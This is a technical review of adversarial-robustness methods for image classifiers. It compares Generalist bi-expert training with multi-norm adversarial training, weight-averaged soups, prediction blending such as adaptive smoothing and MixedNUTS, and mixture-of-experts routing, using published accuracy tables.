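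The most informative comparison available for Generalist is with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights of a single adversarially trained network. Wang, Ye and colleagues list one with 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Generalist's ResNet-18 has 5.6 points higher clean accuracy and 3.8 points lower AutoAttack accuracy. The averaged network is a PreActResNet-18, and the code and training settings also differ, so differences of a point mean little.

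Which of the two is better depends on how one combines the accuracies. Researchers often use one of two averages:

| Measure, CIFAR-10 | Averaged single network | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66.70 | 67.58 |
| Harmonic mean | 62.46 | 60.73 |

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r, 2cr/(c + r), gives extra weight to the lower of the two, whereas the arithmetic mean counts them equally. At Generalist's accuracies, one more point of robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean as much as 3.7 more points of clean accuracy. The two means also rank the networks differently on CIFAR-100, where the averaged network has 57.26% clean accuracy and 25.83% robust accuracy. Generalist leads it by 43.5 to 41.5 on the arithmetic mean but trails it by 34.7 to 35.6 on the harmonic mean.

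There is no strong reason to prefer either average. A user could instead weight the two accuracies by the share q of incoming images that an attacker alters at full strength. Expected accuracy is then (1 − q)c + qr, where c is clean accuracy and r is robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it is higher for Generalist when q is below about 59%. Few classifiers face attacks on most of their inputs, so by this measure Generalist is usually the better choice. But when q is below about 8%, an ordinary network with 93% clean accuracy and no robustness does better still. A user for whom each successful attack does great harm would give robust accuracy more weight.

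Compared with the averaged network, Generalist loses 0.7 points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy it gains. TRADES loses about 2 points of robustness for each point gained when λ is lowered from 6 to 1. Generalist therefore gains clean accuracy with less loss of robustness than lowering λ in TRADES does. This advantage can't come from using an EMA alone, since the averaged network uses one too.

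A rough calculation supports this. Wang and Wang's network trained on the half-and-half loss had 87.84% clean and 40.06% robust accuracy. If an EMA improved this network as much as it improved a similar one trained with standard adversarial training, the network would reach about 89.7% clean and 42.4% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy would then be slightly higher than Generalist's, but its robust accuracy would be 3.6 points lower.

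The same estimate for the larger network must also allow for a weak baseline. The standard network seems to have lost nearly 5 points of robustness to poor training. If the half-and-half network, with 89.27% clean accuracy and 44.81% robust accuracy, lost as much, restoring those points and adding the benefit of an EMA would give it about 90.5% and 50.4%, compared with Generalist's 91.03% and 52.91%. Generalist keeps some advantage in both cases, but the estimates assume that gains measured on one loss carry over to another, and an actual run could easily differ by a couple of points.

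### Results from other groups

Independent tests of Generalist are scarce. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* reports that Generalist reaches 88.10% clean accuracy and 45.99% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in a table whose baselines match the paper's ResNet-18 results. Generalist's figures under the other attacks also differ slightly from Wang and Wang's, so the results probably come from a new run. If so, the main result holds up well. Clean accuracy is a point lower than in the original paper, and robustness is practically the same. Generalist leads standard adversarial training by 4.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.2 points under AutoAttack.

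The same table includes the paper's own method, CKTAT, which starts adversarial training from an ordinary network's weights and uses that network's softened predictions as labels. The version that favours clean accuracy has 86.54% clean and 50.01% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower than Generalist's, and its robust accuracy is 4 points higher.

Single-network methods have also caught up with bi-expert training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CURE reaches 86.76% clean accuracy and 49.69% robust accuracy, 2.3 points lower and 3.6 points higher than Generalist, respectively. With a WideResNet-34-10, however, CURE reaches 87.05% and 52.10%, both lower than Generalist's results with a WideResNet-32-10.

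Waseda and colleagues provide the strongest challenge. Their method normalises clean and attacked images separately and blocks one harmful part of the gradient. The table compares Generalist with the version of their method that also averages its weights, again giving clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent. The larger networks are a WideResNet-34-10 for Waseda's group and a WideResNet-32-10 for Generalist.

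| Data and network | Waseda and colleagues, with averaging | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.44 / 50.28 | 89.09 / 46.07 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 90.06 / 54.03 | 91.03 / 52.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.17 / 24.36 | 62.97 / 23.96 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 72.37 / 27.31 | 66.66 / 26.86 |

On CIFAR-10, Generalist and the single network each lead on one measure. On CIFAR-100, the single network has 4 to 6 points more clean accuracy and is slightly more robust. A more favourable training set-up doesn't seem to explain the ResNet-18's lead, because the standard ResNet-18 baseline of Waseda's group had lower clean and robust accuracy than Wang and Wang's on both datasets. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the baseline of Waseda's group had 2.1 points more clean accuracy than Wang and Wang's, which could explain less than half of the single network's 5.7-point lead. Generalist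 might improve on CIFAR-100 with tuning, since Wang and Wang did none specifically for that dataset, but two experts are clearly not necessary for results of this quality.

### The missing experiments

The most useful missing experiment would train a single network on Generalist's schedule. The network would train only on attacked images until epoch 80, then the weight on the adversarial loss would fall steadily from 1 to 0 by epoch 120. It would use the same EMA as Generalist and the robust expert's learning rate and weight decay. Wang and Wang's half-and-half baseline weights both losses equally throughout, so it doesn't test the effect of a late shift towards clean images. That shift could explain much of the gain, since Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that robustness largely survives brief clean training.

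If the single network matched Generalist, separate experts would be unnecessary, and any shortfall would measure what separation adds. The experiment would take about as much computation as training Generalist once. Wang and Wang's published code already runs every attack at the end of training, so only the training loop would need to change.

Separate normalisation should be tested on its own, because it improved both clean and robust accuracy in single networks trained by Waseda's group. Comparing Generalist with a half-and-half network that uses separate normalisation statistics and an EMA would show whether separate weights bring any further gain.

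Replacing Generalist's clean expert with a second robust one would show how much of the robustness comes from averaging two networks and restarting them together. A second experiment could run the preferred schedule with several final values of γ and plot clean and robust accuracy beside those of TRADES with an EMA at several values of λ. This would compare the two methods across a range of trade-offs. Most published comparisons set one pair of accuracies for Generalist against one or two for each competing method, so a different balance between clean and robust accuracy can look like a difference in quality.

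## Experts for several kinds of attack

Generalist's robust expert is trained only on attacks within an ℓ∞ budget, but an attacker can change an image in other ways. A network that withstands small changes to every colour value may fail when a few values change a lot. Wang, Mo and colleagues therefore extended the method in 2025 with an expert for ℓ2 attacks, which either replaces the clean expert or is added alongside it.

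### Why robustness in one norm transfers poorly

The changes that an ℓ∞ budget permits form a cube around the image, and those that an ℓ2 budget permits form a ball. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 and 128/255, neither shape contains the other. The corners of the cube lie well outside the ball, but the ball extends beyond the faces of the cube, since an ℓ2 attacker can change 16 values by 32 levels each, while an ℓ∞ attacker can change any value by at most 8. Many researchers add an ℓ1 budget of 12, which limits the sum of the absolute changes and lets an attacker move 12 colour values across their whole range.

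Which attack does the most damage depends on how many values a classifier relies on. Suppose its score is the sum of k colour values. The ℓ∞ attack can lower the score by 8k/255, the ℓ2 attack by √k × 128/255, and the ℓ1 attack by up to 12.

| Values in the sum (k) | Drop under ℓ∞ attack | Drop under ℓ2 attack | Largest drop under ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 96.4 | 27.8 | 12 |
| 256 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 12 |
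| 16 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 12 |

Training a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks favours large weights on a few inputs, while training against ℓ1 attacks favours small weights on many.

Deep networks show a similar conflict. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks. The network had 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but only 6.3% under ℓ1 attack. Training against ℓ1 attacks instead gave 59.5% under ℓ1 and 22.1% under ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm lies between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and both networks kept at least 59% accuracy under ℓ2 attack.

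Rankings based only on ℓ∞ attacks don't show this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench against several norms. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it.

### Training one network against several norms

The two simplest remedies, by Tramèr and Boneh, generate a separate attack on each training image for each of the three norms. One trains on the average of the three losses, and the other on only the largest. Both take about three times as long as training against one norm.

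Multi steepest descent (MSD), from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), builds a single attack instead. At every step, it tries one move for each of three norms, projects each result back into that norm's budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss. All three moves use the same gradient, so MSD takes only about twice as long as ordinary adversarial training.

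Croce and Hein's extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and runs just one of them on each batch, picking the norm with the higher recent error more often. It leaves out ℓ2 because a linear classifier that is robust to both attacks is also robust to ℓ2 attacks within the budget of 0.5. Such a classifier has a flat boundary, so if neither the ℓ1 region nor the ℓ∞ region crosses it, no point on a straight line between them does either. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the two regions together has a radius of only 0.22, but adding the points between them raises the radius to just over 0.6. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but E-AT still reached 66.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attack without training on such attacks, compared with 68.7% for training on ℓ2 attacks alone.

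*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trains a network on the worse of two attacks, usually ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For images that the network already classifies correctly under one attack, it adds a penalty that pulls the output under the other attack towards the output under the first. This helps the network keep its existing robustness while it learns to resist attacks in a new norm.

RAMP also contains something close to bi-expert training. In every epoch, it trains one copy of the current network on clean images and another on attacked ones, then compares how the weights changed in each layer. If the two changes point in broadly similar directions, RAMP mixes part of the clean change into the adversarial one. Otherwise it discards the clean change for that layer. This resembles Generalist with redistribution after every epoch and a separate mixing ratio for each layer. With ℓ∞ attacks alone, this procedure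 raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%.

The next table gives percentage accuracies for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column counts only images the network classifies correctly under all three attacks. The RAMP figures come from Jiang and Singh, and the rest from Croce and Hein.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
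|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 attacks only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 attacks only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| Average of three losses | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| Largest of three losses | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
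| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

Joint training works fairly well here. Training on the largest loss raises ℓ1 accuracy by 42 points compared with training on ℓ∞ attacks alone, while lowering ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.6 points. RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over that method is no larger than the variation between runs.

### Generalist with two or three experts

Wang, Mo and colleagues tested two new versions of Generalist. One replaces the clean expert with an expert that trains on ℓ2 attacks. The other keeps the clean expert and adds the ℓ2 expert as a third, so the global model's update becomes

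θg ← 0.999 θg + 0.001 [γ1 θ∞ + γ2 θn + (1 − γ1 − γ2) θ2]

Here θ∞, θn and θ2 are the weights of the ℓ∞, clean and ℓ2 experts. The ℓ∞ expert's share, γ1, falls from 1 to 0 between epochs 80 and 120, following the schedule already described. The preferred rule for the clean expert is γ2 = 0.5(1 − γ1), which splits the remainder equally between the clean and ℓ2 experts. At epoch 100, the shares are therefore 50% for the ℓ∞ expert and 25% for each of the others. Changing the factor of 0.5 trades clean accuracy against ℓ2 accuracy.

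The table gives results for WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, with both robust accuracies measured by AutoAttack. The last column is the mean of the two, which Wang, Mo and colleagues call "union" robustness.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Mean of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 87.32 | 46.11 | 53.97 | 50.04 |
| MSD | 86.27 | 46.65 | 67.12 | 56.89 |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ experts | 91.03 | 52.91 | 58.95 | 55.93 |
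| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 experts | 88.10 | 53.29 | 68.07 | 60.68 |
| Generalist, all three experts | 89.66 | 50.62 | 63.44 | 57.03 |

Adding a clean expert to the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 pair gains 1.6 points of clean accuracy but loses 2.7 points under ℓ∞ attack and 4.6 under ℓ2 attack. Adding an ℓ2 expert to the clean and ℓ∞ pair gains 4.5 points under ℓ2 attack but loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.3 under ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-100, the same addition gains 3.7 points under ℓ2 attack and loses only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 under ℓ∞ attack.

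On CIFAR-10, the three-expert model has lower ℓ∞ accuracy than either pair, which is odd. If the clean and ℓ∞ pair uses the same schedule, the only change is that the ℓ2 expert takes half of the clean expert's share. This should raise ℓ∞ accuracy, because training on ℓ2 attacks gives a network some ℓ∞ robustness and clean training gives it almost none. Averaging three experts that have moved in different directions may harm the model more than averaging two. The choice of checkpoint may also explain the drop, since selecting for a three-way balance can favour a different epoch.

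The ℓ2 expert also needs its own attack on every batch, which nearly doubles the computation for training, from 12 gradient computations per batch to 23.

On ImageNet, the three versions of Generalist differ by less than 0.7 points on every measure. The ℓ2 budget there is 64/255, about 0.25, while Croce and Hein used 2 for the same kind of image. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change all of them by 4 levels, but under the smaller ℓ2 budget, an attacker could change only 256 of them by that much. Standard adversarial training already resists such a weak ℓ2 attack, so an ℓ2 expert can add little.

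The joint methods also look weaker in this comparison than in their developers' own tests. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang, Mo and colleagues report 72.68% clean, 34.98% ℓ∞ and 55.70% ℓ2 accuracy for E-AT. Croce and Hein's figures for a very similar network are 8 to 11 points higher. Wang, Mo and colleagues also list RAMP among the baselines in their text, but the corresponding row and reference are for a different method, robust mode connectivity.

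A fairer comparison for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 pair is Croce and Hein's network trained on the largest of three losses. Generalist's ResNet-18 has 86.94% clean, 46.24% ℓ∞ and 65.09% ℓ2 accuracy, against 80.4%, 45.7% and 66.0% for Croce and Hein's network. The two are about equally robust in these norms, and Generalist is 6.5 points more accurate on clean images. But Croce and Hein's network also has 48.6% accuracy under ℓ1 attack, and training for that probably lowered its clean accuracy. Wang, Mo and colleagues did not test Generalist against ℓ1 attacks.

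### Why the mean is not the union

Union accuracy usually means the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted attack. *S2O* (2026) points out that it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. Wang, Mo and colleagues instead report the mean of the accuracies, which overstates union accuracy whenever the accuracies differ. For the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 pair with the WideResNet, they report 60.68%, but union accuracy is at most 53.29%.

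Mean accuracy across attacks lets good results against a weak attack offset failures against a strong one, although an attacker would choose the strong one. In an extreme example from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network trained on ℓ2 attacks averages 36.28% accuracy across four types of attack but classifies only 1.24% of images correctly under all four.

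The union depends on the two accuracies and on how many images both attacks fool. With accuracies of 53.29% and 68.07%, it could be anywhere from 21.36% to 53.29%, but it is probably near the top of that range. For the jointly trained networks in the earlier table, the union is always within 2 points of the lowest single accuracy, even with three norms. The gap reached almost 4 points in some of Croce and Hein's fine-tuning tests.

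If Generalist's union accuracy is also close to its lowest single accuracy, its ranking changes. Replacing the clean expert with an ℓ2 expert raises the mean by 4.8 points, but it raises the upper limit on the union by only 0.4 and lowers clean accuracy by 2.9. Someone who expects the worse of the two attacks would gain almost nothing from it. But Generalist's lead over MSD would probably grow from 3.8 points to about 6 or 7, because MSD is weak in the harder ℓ∞ norm.

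### Averaging fine-tuned robust models once

In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) combined experts for different norms more simply. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against one norm for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned a copy for each of the other two norms for 10 epochs. They averaged the weights of the three models, trying every combination of shares in steps of 0.2.

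The shared robust start makes this possible because the copies stay close enough to average and can learn a new norm in 10 epochs. An ordinary network is a poor starting point for such short training. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with E-AT for three epochs, they got 66.6% clean and 29.8% union accuracy starting from an ordinary network, and 82.3% and 41.2% starting from an ℓ∞-robust one.

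Generalist's last 40 epochs follow a similar pattern, except that it copies and averages repeatedly, while the soup does so once.

Averaging moved robustness smoothly from one norm to another. When the norms were similar, some averages were more robust to one of them than the network trained specifically for it. For example, a mixture of 90% of the ℓ∞-robust network and 10% of its ℓ2 copy had higher ℓ∞ accuracy than the original. Averaging alone often raises robust accuracy, so the ℓ2 training may not be the reason for this gain.

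The soups did less well against all three norms together. The best soup had a union accuracy of 42.0%, while fine-tuning the same kind of robust network on the largest of the three losses gave 47.2%. That soup contained only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks, which fits Croce and Hein's argument that these two norms are enough. When Croce and colleagues combined norms in pairs, joint training again beat averaging for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, but the two methods did about equally well for the other pairs.

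This tests separation more directly than any published experiment on Generalist, because the soups and the jointly trained networks used the same fine-tuning schedule and attacks. Separate training followed by a single average did no better than joint training when the goals were similar, and about five points worse when they conflicted most. This result matches the quadratic examples, in which a plain average falls behind joint training when the two losses curve in different directions. Generalist's repeated averaging might narrow that gap, but nobody has compared it with joint training from the same starting point.

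Soups are more useful when the right balance is unknown in advance. Croce and colleagues combined an ordinary image model with three robust ones and chose each model's share using 1,000 labelled images from each new dataset. On ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs, the chosen soup reached 69.34% accuracy, compared with 64.45% for an independently trained ordinary model and 55.44% for the ℓ∞-robust model.

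### Choosing experts from a curve

More recent work avoids forcing one set of weights to serve every norm. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, start with an ℓ1-robust network and an ℓ∞-robust one, with weights θ1 and θ2, and join them by a curve:

(1 − t)²θ1 + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ2, for t between 0 and 1

Every point on the curve is a weighted average of three sets of weights. Training adjusts only ω, using MSD attacks on networks at random points along the curve, so it optimizes the averaged networks for robustness. In Generalist, the training of each expert doesn't account for how well its weights will average with those of the others.

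On CIFAR-100, networks near each end of the curve were most accurate against attacks in that end's norm, and ℓ2 accuracy peaked in between. Zhang and Wang pick the best network for clean images and the best for each norm, considering only networks whose weakest robust accuracy is within 2 points of the best on the curve. They keep four versions of each of the three layers that matter most for robustness and share the rest. A small added router selects one version of each of these layers for every image.

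With a WideResNet-28-10, this gave 58.34% clean accuracy and 18.23% union accuracy in the strict sense. On the same measures, MSD reached 54.72% and 15.21%, and a single network chosen from a similar curve reached 55.65% and 15.86%.

An attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that steers images to the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert fail. Accuracy was 19.71% under the standard ℓ∞ attack and 14.58% under theirs. If the second figure is for the whole model, its union accuracy is at most 14.58%, which is lower than that of the single network from the curve. The targeted attack did more damage when the experts were allowed to specialise more. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, widening the limit from 2 points to 10 raised accuracy under the standard ℓ∞ attack from 41.96% to 47.53%, but lowered it under the targeted attack from 38.18% to 15.67%.

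## Combining separate experts without averaging their weights

Averaging the weights of a clean expert and a robust one works only if the two networks have the same architecture and their weights stay close during training. Other methods avoid this restriction by blending the experts' predictions, sending each image to one of several experts, switching a small part of a shared network, or training a new network to imitate both experts. Most of them need more computation, storage or information at test time than a single network, and several give an attacker an extra part to target.

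### Blending two predictions

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run an accurate classifier and a robust one on every image. For each class, they combine the two probabilities:

blended probability = (1 − α) × accurate classifier's probability + α × robust classifier's probability

The robust classifier's share of the blend, α, is at least ½. The two classifiers can differ in design, size and training data, and blending them requires no further training. The table shows an invented example in which α = 0.6 and the input is a picture of a cat.

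| Image | Classifier | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accurate | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Clean | Robust | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Clean | Blend | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Attacked | Accurate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attacked | Robust | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Attacked | Blend | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

On the clean image, the robust classifier wrongly gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat", but only by 0.30, so the accurate classifier outweighs it. On the attacked image, the accurate classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, but the robust classifier's probability for "cat" is higher by 0.75, which is just enough to outweigh it. If the robust classifier had given "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, the combined prediction would have been wrong.

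The gap between a classifier's two highest probabilities is its confidence margin. At worst, the accurate classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 1, which adds 1 − α to that class. The robust classifier favours the right class by at least α times its margin, so the blend stays correct if

margin ≥ (1 − α)/α

For α = 0.6, the margin must be at least 0.67. This guarantee assumes nothing about the accurate classifier, so it holds for every attack that leaves the robust classifier with a large enough margin. It depends on blending probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. With raw output scores, which have no upper limit, the accurate classifier, if fooled, could outweigh the robust one however small its share.

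Blending therefore works well if the robust classifier has large margins on the attacked images it gets right and small margins on the clean images it gets wrong. Bai, Anderson and colleagues found this pattern in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose median margin was 0.93 for correct answers under AutoAttack and 0.38 for wrong answers on clean images. An ordinary ResNet-18's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, since its average margin was larger when PGD had fooled it (0.998) than when it classified clean images correctly (0.98).

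They also blended two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one trained with TRADES and one trained ordinarily. The blend reached about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under PGD, a much better combination than they got by lowering λ in TRADES. But the robust classifier needs a large share of the blend. When Hou and Liu combined their five ResNet-18 networks, each trained at a different budget, the ensemble had 94.46% clean accuracy but only 20.13% under PGD at 8/255. If the networks had equal votes, the one trained at 8/255 had only 20% of the vote.

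### Letting a network choose the share

In principle, α could be 0 whenever the accurate classifier is right and 1 otherwise. The blend would then match the accurate classifier's clean accuracy and the robust classifier's robust accuracy, but this requires knowing the right answer. Adaptive smoothing keeps the weights of both classifiers fixed and trains a third network, the mixing network, to estimate a good α for each image from their internal features.

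Robust overfitting complicates the mixing network's training. One robust ResNet-18 correctly classified 93.01% of attacked training images but only 45.55% of attacked test images. A mixing network that learned only from the blend's errors on training images would therefore rely too much on the robust classifier. Bai, Anderson and colleagues added a second loss that rewards the network for picking the more suitable classifier for each type of image.

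The mixing network also gives an attacker a new target, since an attack that lowers α shifts the blend toward the fragile classifier. The table shows percentage accuracies on CIFAR-100 for mixing networks trained on different attacks. A "partial" attack cannot use the mixing network's gradient, while a "full" attack can.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Partial PGD | Full PGD | Full AutoAttack |
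|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial PGD | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 |
| Full PGD | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 |

The first mixing network does very well against the attack it was trained on, but its accuracy drops by over 16 points under full AutoAttack. The third network holds up much better, with 32.80% accuracy even under an attack designed to lower α. The robust classifier alone had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack, so the third network gains 11.7 points on clean images and loses about 4 under attack. An attack unlike those used in training might still reduce accuracy further. Setting a minimum value for α would restore the guarantee for images with large enough margins.

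### MixedNUTS

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, removed the mixing network and instead changed how confident the two classifiers are. They give the accurate classifier's chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The classifier is already almost certain when an attack fools it, so this makes little difference under attack, but it strengthens correct answers on clean images. The robust classifier's output scores go through three steps before they become probabilities:

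1. Rescale the scores for each image to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Add a constant c, then apply GELU, a function that hardly changes large positive numbers but moves negative ones close to zero.
3. Raise each result to a power p, keeping its sign, and multiply it by a constant s.

Suppose the two highest rescaled scores are 3.0 and 1.5 for one image, and 2.0 and 1.8 for another. The gap for the first image is 7.5 times the gap for the second. Setting c = −1 and p = 3 raises this ratio to about 21, so confident answers gain much more influence than doubtful ones.

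The blend uses the accurate classifier's answer unless the robust classifier gives its own answer a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than it gives the accurate classifier's answer. On CIFAR-100, the chosen α is 0.986, which makes this threshold 0.014. Even with α this close to 1, the accurate classifier still decides many of the cases where the robust classifier is doubtful, because the three steps reduce the robust classifier's margins there below the threshold.

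To choose s, p, c and α, Bai, Zhou and colleagues first attack about 1,000 images, which takes roughly an hour on one graphics card for CIFAR-100. They then try 512 combinations of s, p and c in under ten seconds. For each combination, they set α so that 98.5% of the robust classifier's correct answers under attack keep a sufficient margin (99% on ImageNet). They pick the combination for which the fewest wrong answers on clean images have margins above the threshold. The operator can later change the balance by repeating only the quick search.

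The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. The last column shows how much more computation the blend needs per image than the robust classifier alone.

| Data | Accurate classifier | Robust classifier | MixedNUTS | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0.00 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0.00 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 39% |
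| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0.00 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 101% |

These classifiers are far larger than Generalist's ResNet-18, so each blend is best compared with its own robust classifier. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS loses only 0.11 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains. Adaptive smoothing, with the same two classifiers, reaches 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy, a loss of 0.4 points for each point gained. MixedNUTS does less well on CIFAR-10, where it loses 0.7 points per point gained, about the same as Generalist's rate relative to a single network with averaged weights.

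Testing MixedNUTS fairly requires a special attack. A probability fixed at 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, and GELU flattens many of the robust classifier's scores, so an ordinary gradient attack has little to follow. Bai, Zhou and colleagues therefore built a smooth substitute from the classifiers' original probabilities and used its gradients to attack the real blend. When they routed the robust classifier's gradient only through the transformed scores, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 appeared to be 42.97%, higher than the robust classifier's own. Letting most of the gradient bypass the transformation reduced it to 41.80%. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, then found no further errors, which suggests that the lower figure is reliable.

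### Routing images to experts

A mixture of experts contains several networks and a router that sets how much each contributes. With top-1 routing, only the highest-ranked expert processes the image, so computation stays close to that of one expert, while storage grows with the number of experts. Training determines which images each expert handles, and the experts usually have no assigned goals such as clean or robust accuracy.

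An attack can change which expert the router chooses as well as the expert's answer. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts on CIFAR-10 in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, clean accuracy fell by over 20 points and robust accuracy by over 10 between epochs 80 and 90. They explain that the router had begun sending attacked images to a different expert, which was less robust because training had focused on the mixture's overall output.

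AdvMoE, a 2023 method for convolutional networks, alternates between adversarial training of the router and of the experts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss that pulls the second-ranked expert's output on an attacked image towards its output on the clean one. This better prepares that expert in case an attack makes the router switch to it. In their tests, AdvMoE had 76.83% clean accuracy, 58.67% under PGD and 44.17% under AutoAttack. Their own method had 77.81% clean accuracy and 69.09% under PGD. It had 54.36% under AutoAttack, in a test that lists its clean accuracy as 75.92%.

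The PGD results are not reliable. Even a mixture trained only on clean images appeared to have 52.54% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, where ordinary networks have almost none. Top-1 selection gives the attack no gradient for the choice of expert, but a smooth version of the routing lowered the accuracy only to 46.02%. When the attack targeted the experts and ignored the router, accuracy fell to 3.11%, which is therefore an upper bound on the mixture's robust accuracy.

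To recover clean accuracy, Zhang, Xu and colleagues blend an ordinary mixture with a robust one into what they call a dual model, using the same formula as Bai, Anderson and colleagues. The first version uses the two mixtures as they are. The second continues training them together, alternating between adversarial training of the robust half and clean training of the whole. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.7. AutoAttack targets either the whole model or one half, but the whole model always classifies the attacked images.

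| Dual model | Clean | Attack on whole model | Attack on robust half | Attack on ordinary half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves trained separately | 89.81 | 33.64 | 34.20 | 14.34 |
| Halves then trained together | 92.29 | 54.55 | 51.13 | 45.55 |

The main results use the attack on the whole model, but the attack on the ordinary half is stronger. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 14.34% for the first version and 45.55% for the second. On Tiny-ImageNet at 2/255, the second version's robust accuracy falls from 52.91% under the attack on the whole model to 28.82% under the attack on the ordinary half. Zhang, Xu and colleagues judge a single mixture by the most damaging of three attacks, and the same standard should apply to the dual model.

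A clean accuracy of 92.29% with 45.55% robust accuracy would still be a strong result for ResNet-18 experts. But an attack on the whole model should be at least as strong as an attack on one half, so AutoAttack is probably missing the most damaging changes to the input, and the true robust accuracy may be lower. Bai, Anderson and colleagues made the same check on their simple blend and found that, for α above 0.55, attacking either classifier separately did no more damage than attacking the blend.

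The separately trained dual model probably fails because its robust half has small margins. With α = 0.7, a correct answer is safe only if its margin is at least 0.43, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues suspect that the robust half has low confidence. Training the two halves further together raised both clean and robust accuracy, so keeping their training entirely separate was a disadvantage in this case.

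### Switching a small part of one network

Clean and attacked images produce different signal statistics, so separate normalisation layers help a shared network. AdvProp, from 2020, trains one set of these layers on clean images and another on attacked ones. After training, it uses only the clean set, because it was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues found in 2023 that adapters, small parts specific to each kind of image, could replace the separate normalisation layers. In an image transformer, each kind of image needed only its own version of one learned input vector. Blending the two vectors gave intermediate balances between clean and robust accuracy.

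Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network can adjust to any attack budget, not just switch between clean and attacked images. The user supplies the budget ε with each image. The network converts ε into a set of sine and cosine values, and a small added network turns these into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of a layer's output, F(x):

adjusted output = (1 + Γ(ε)) × F(x) + B(ε)

During training, the program picks a budget ε at random, attacks the image within that budget and gives ε to the network. The best ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was trained with a budget of zero about 43% of the time and with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 about 14% of the time each. The added parts increase the number of weights by 4.6% and the computation by less than 0.1%.

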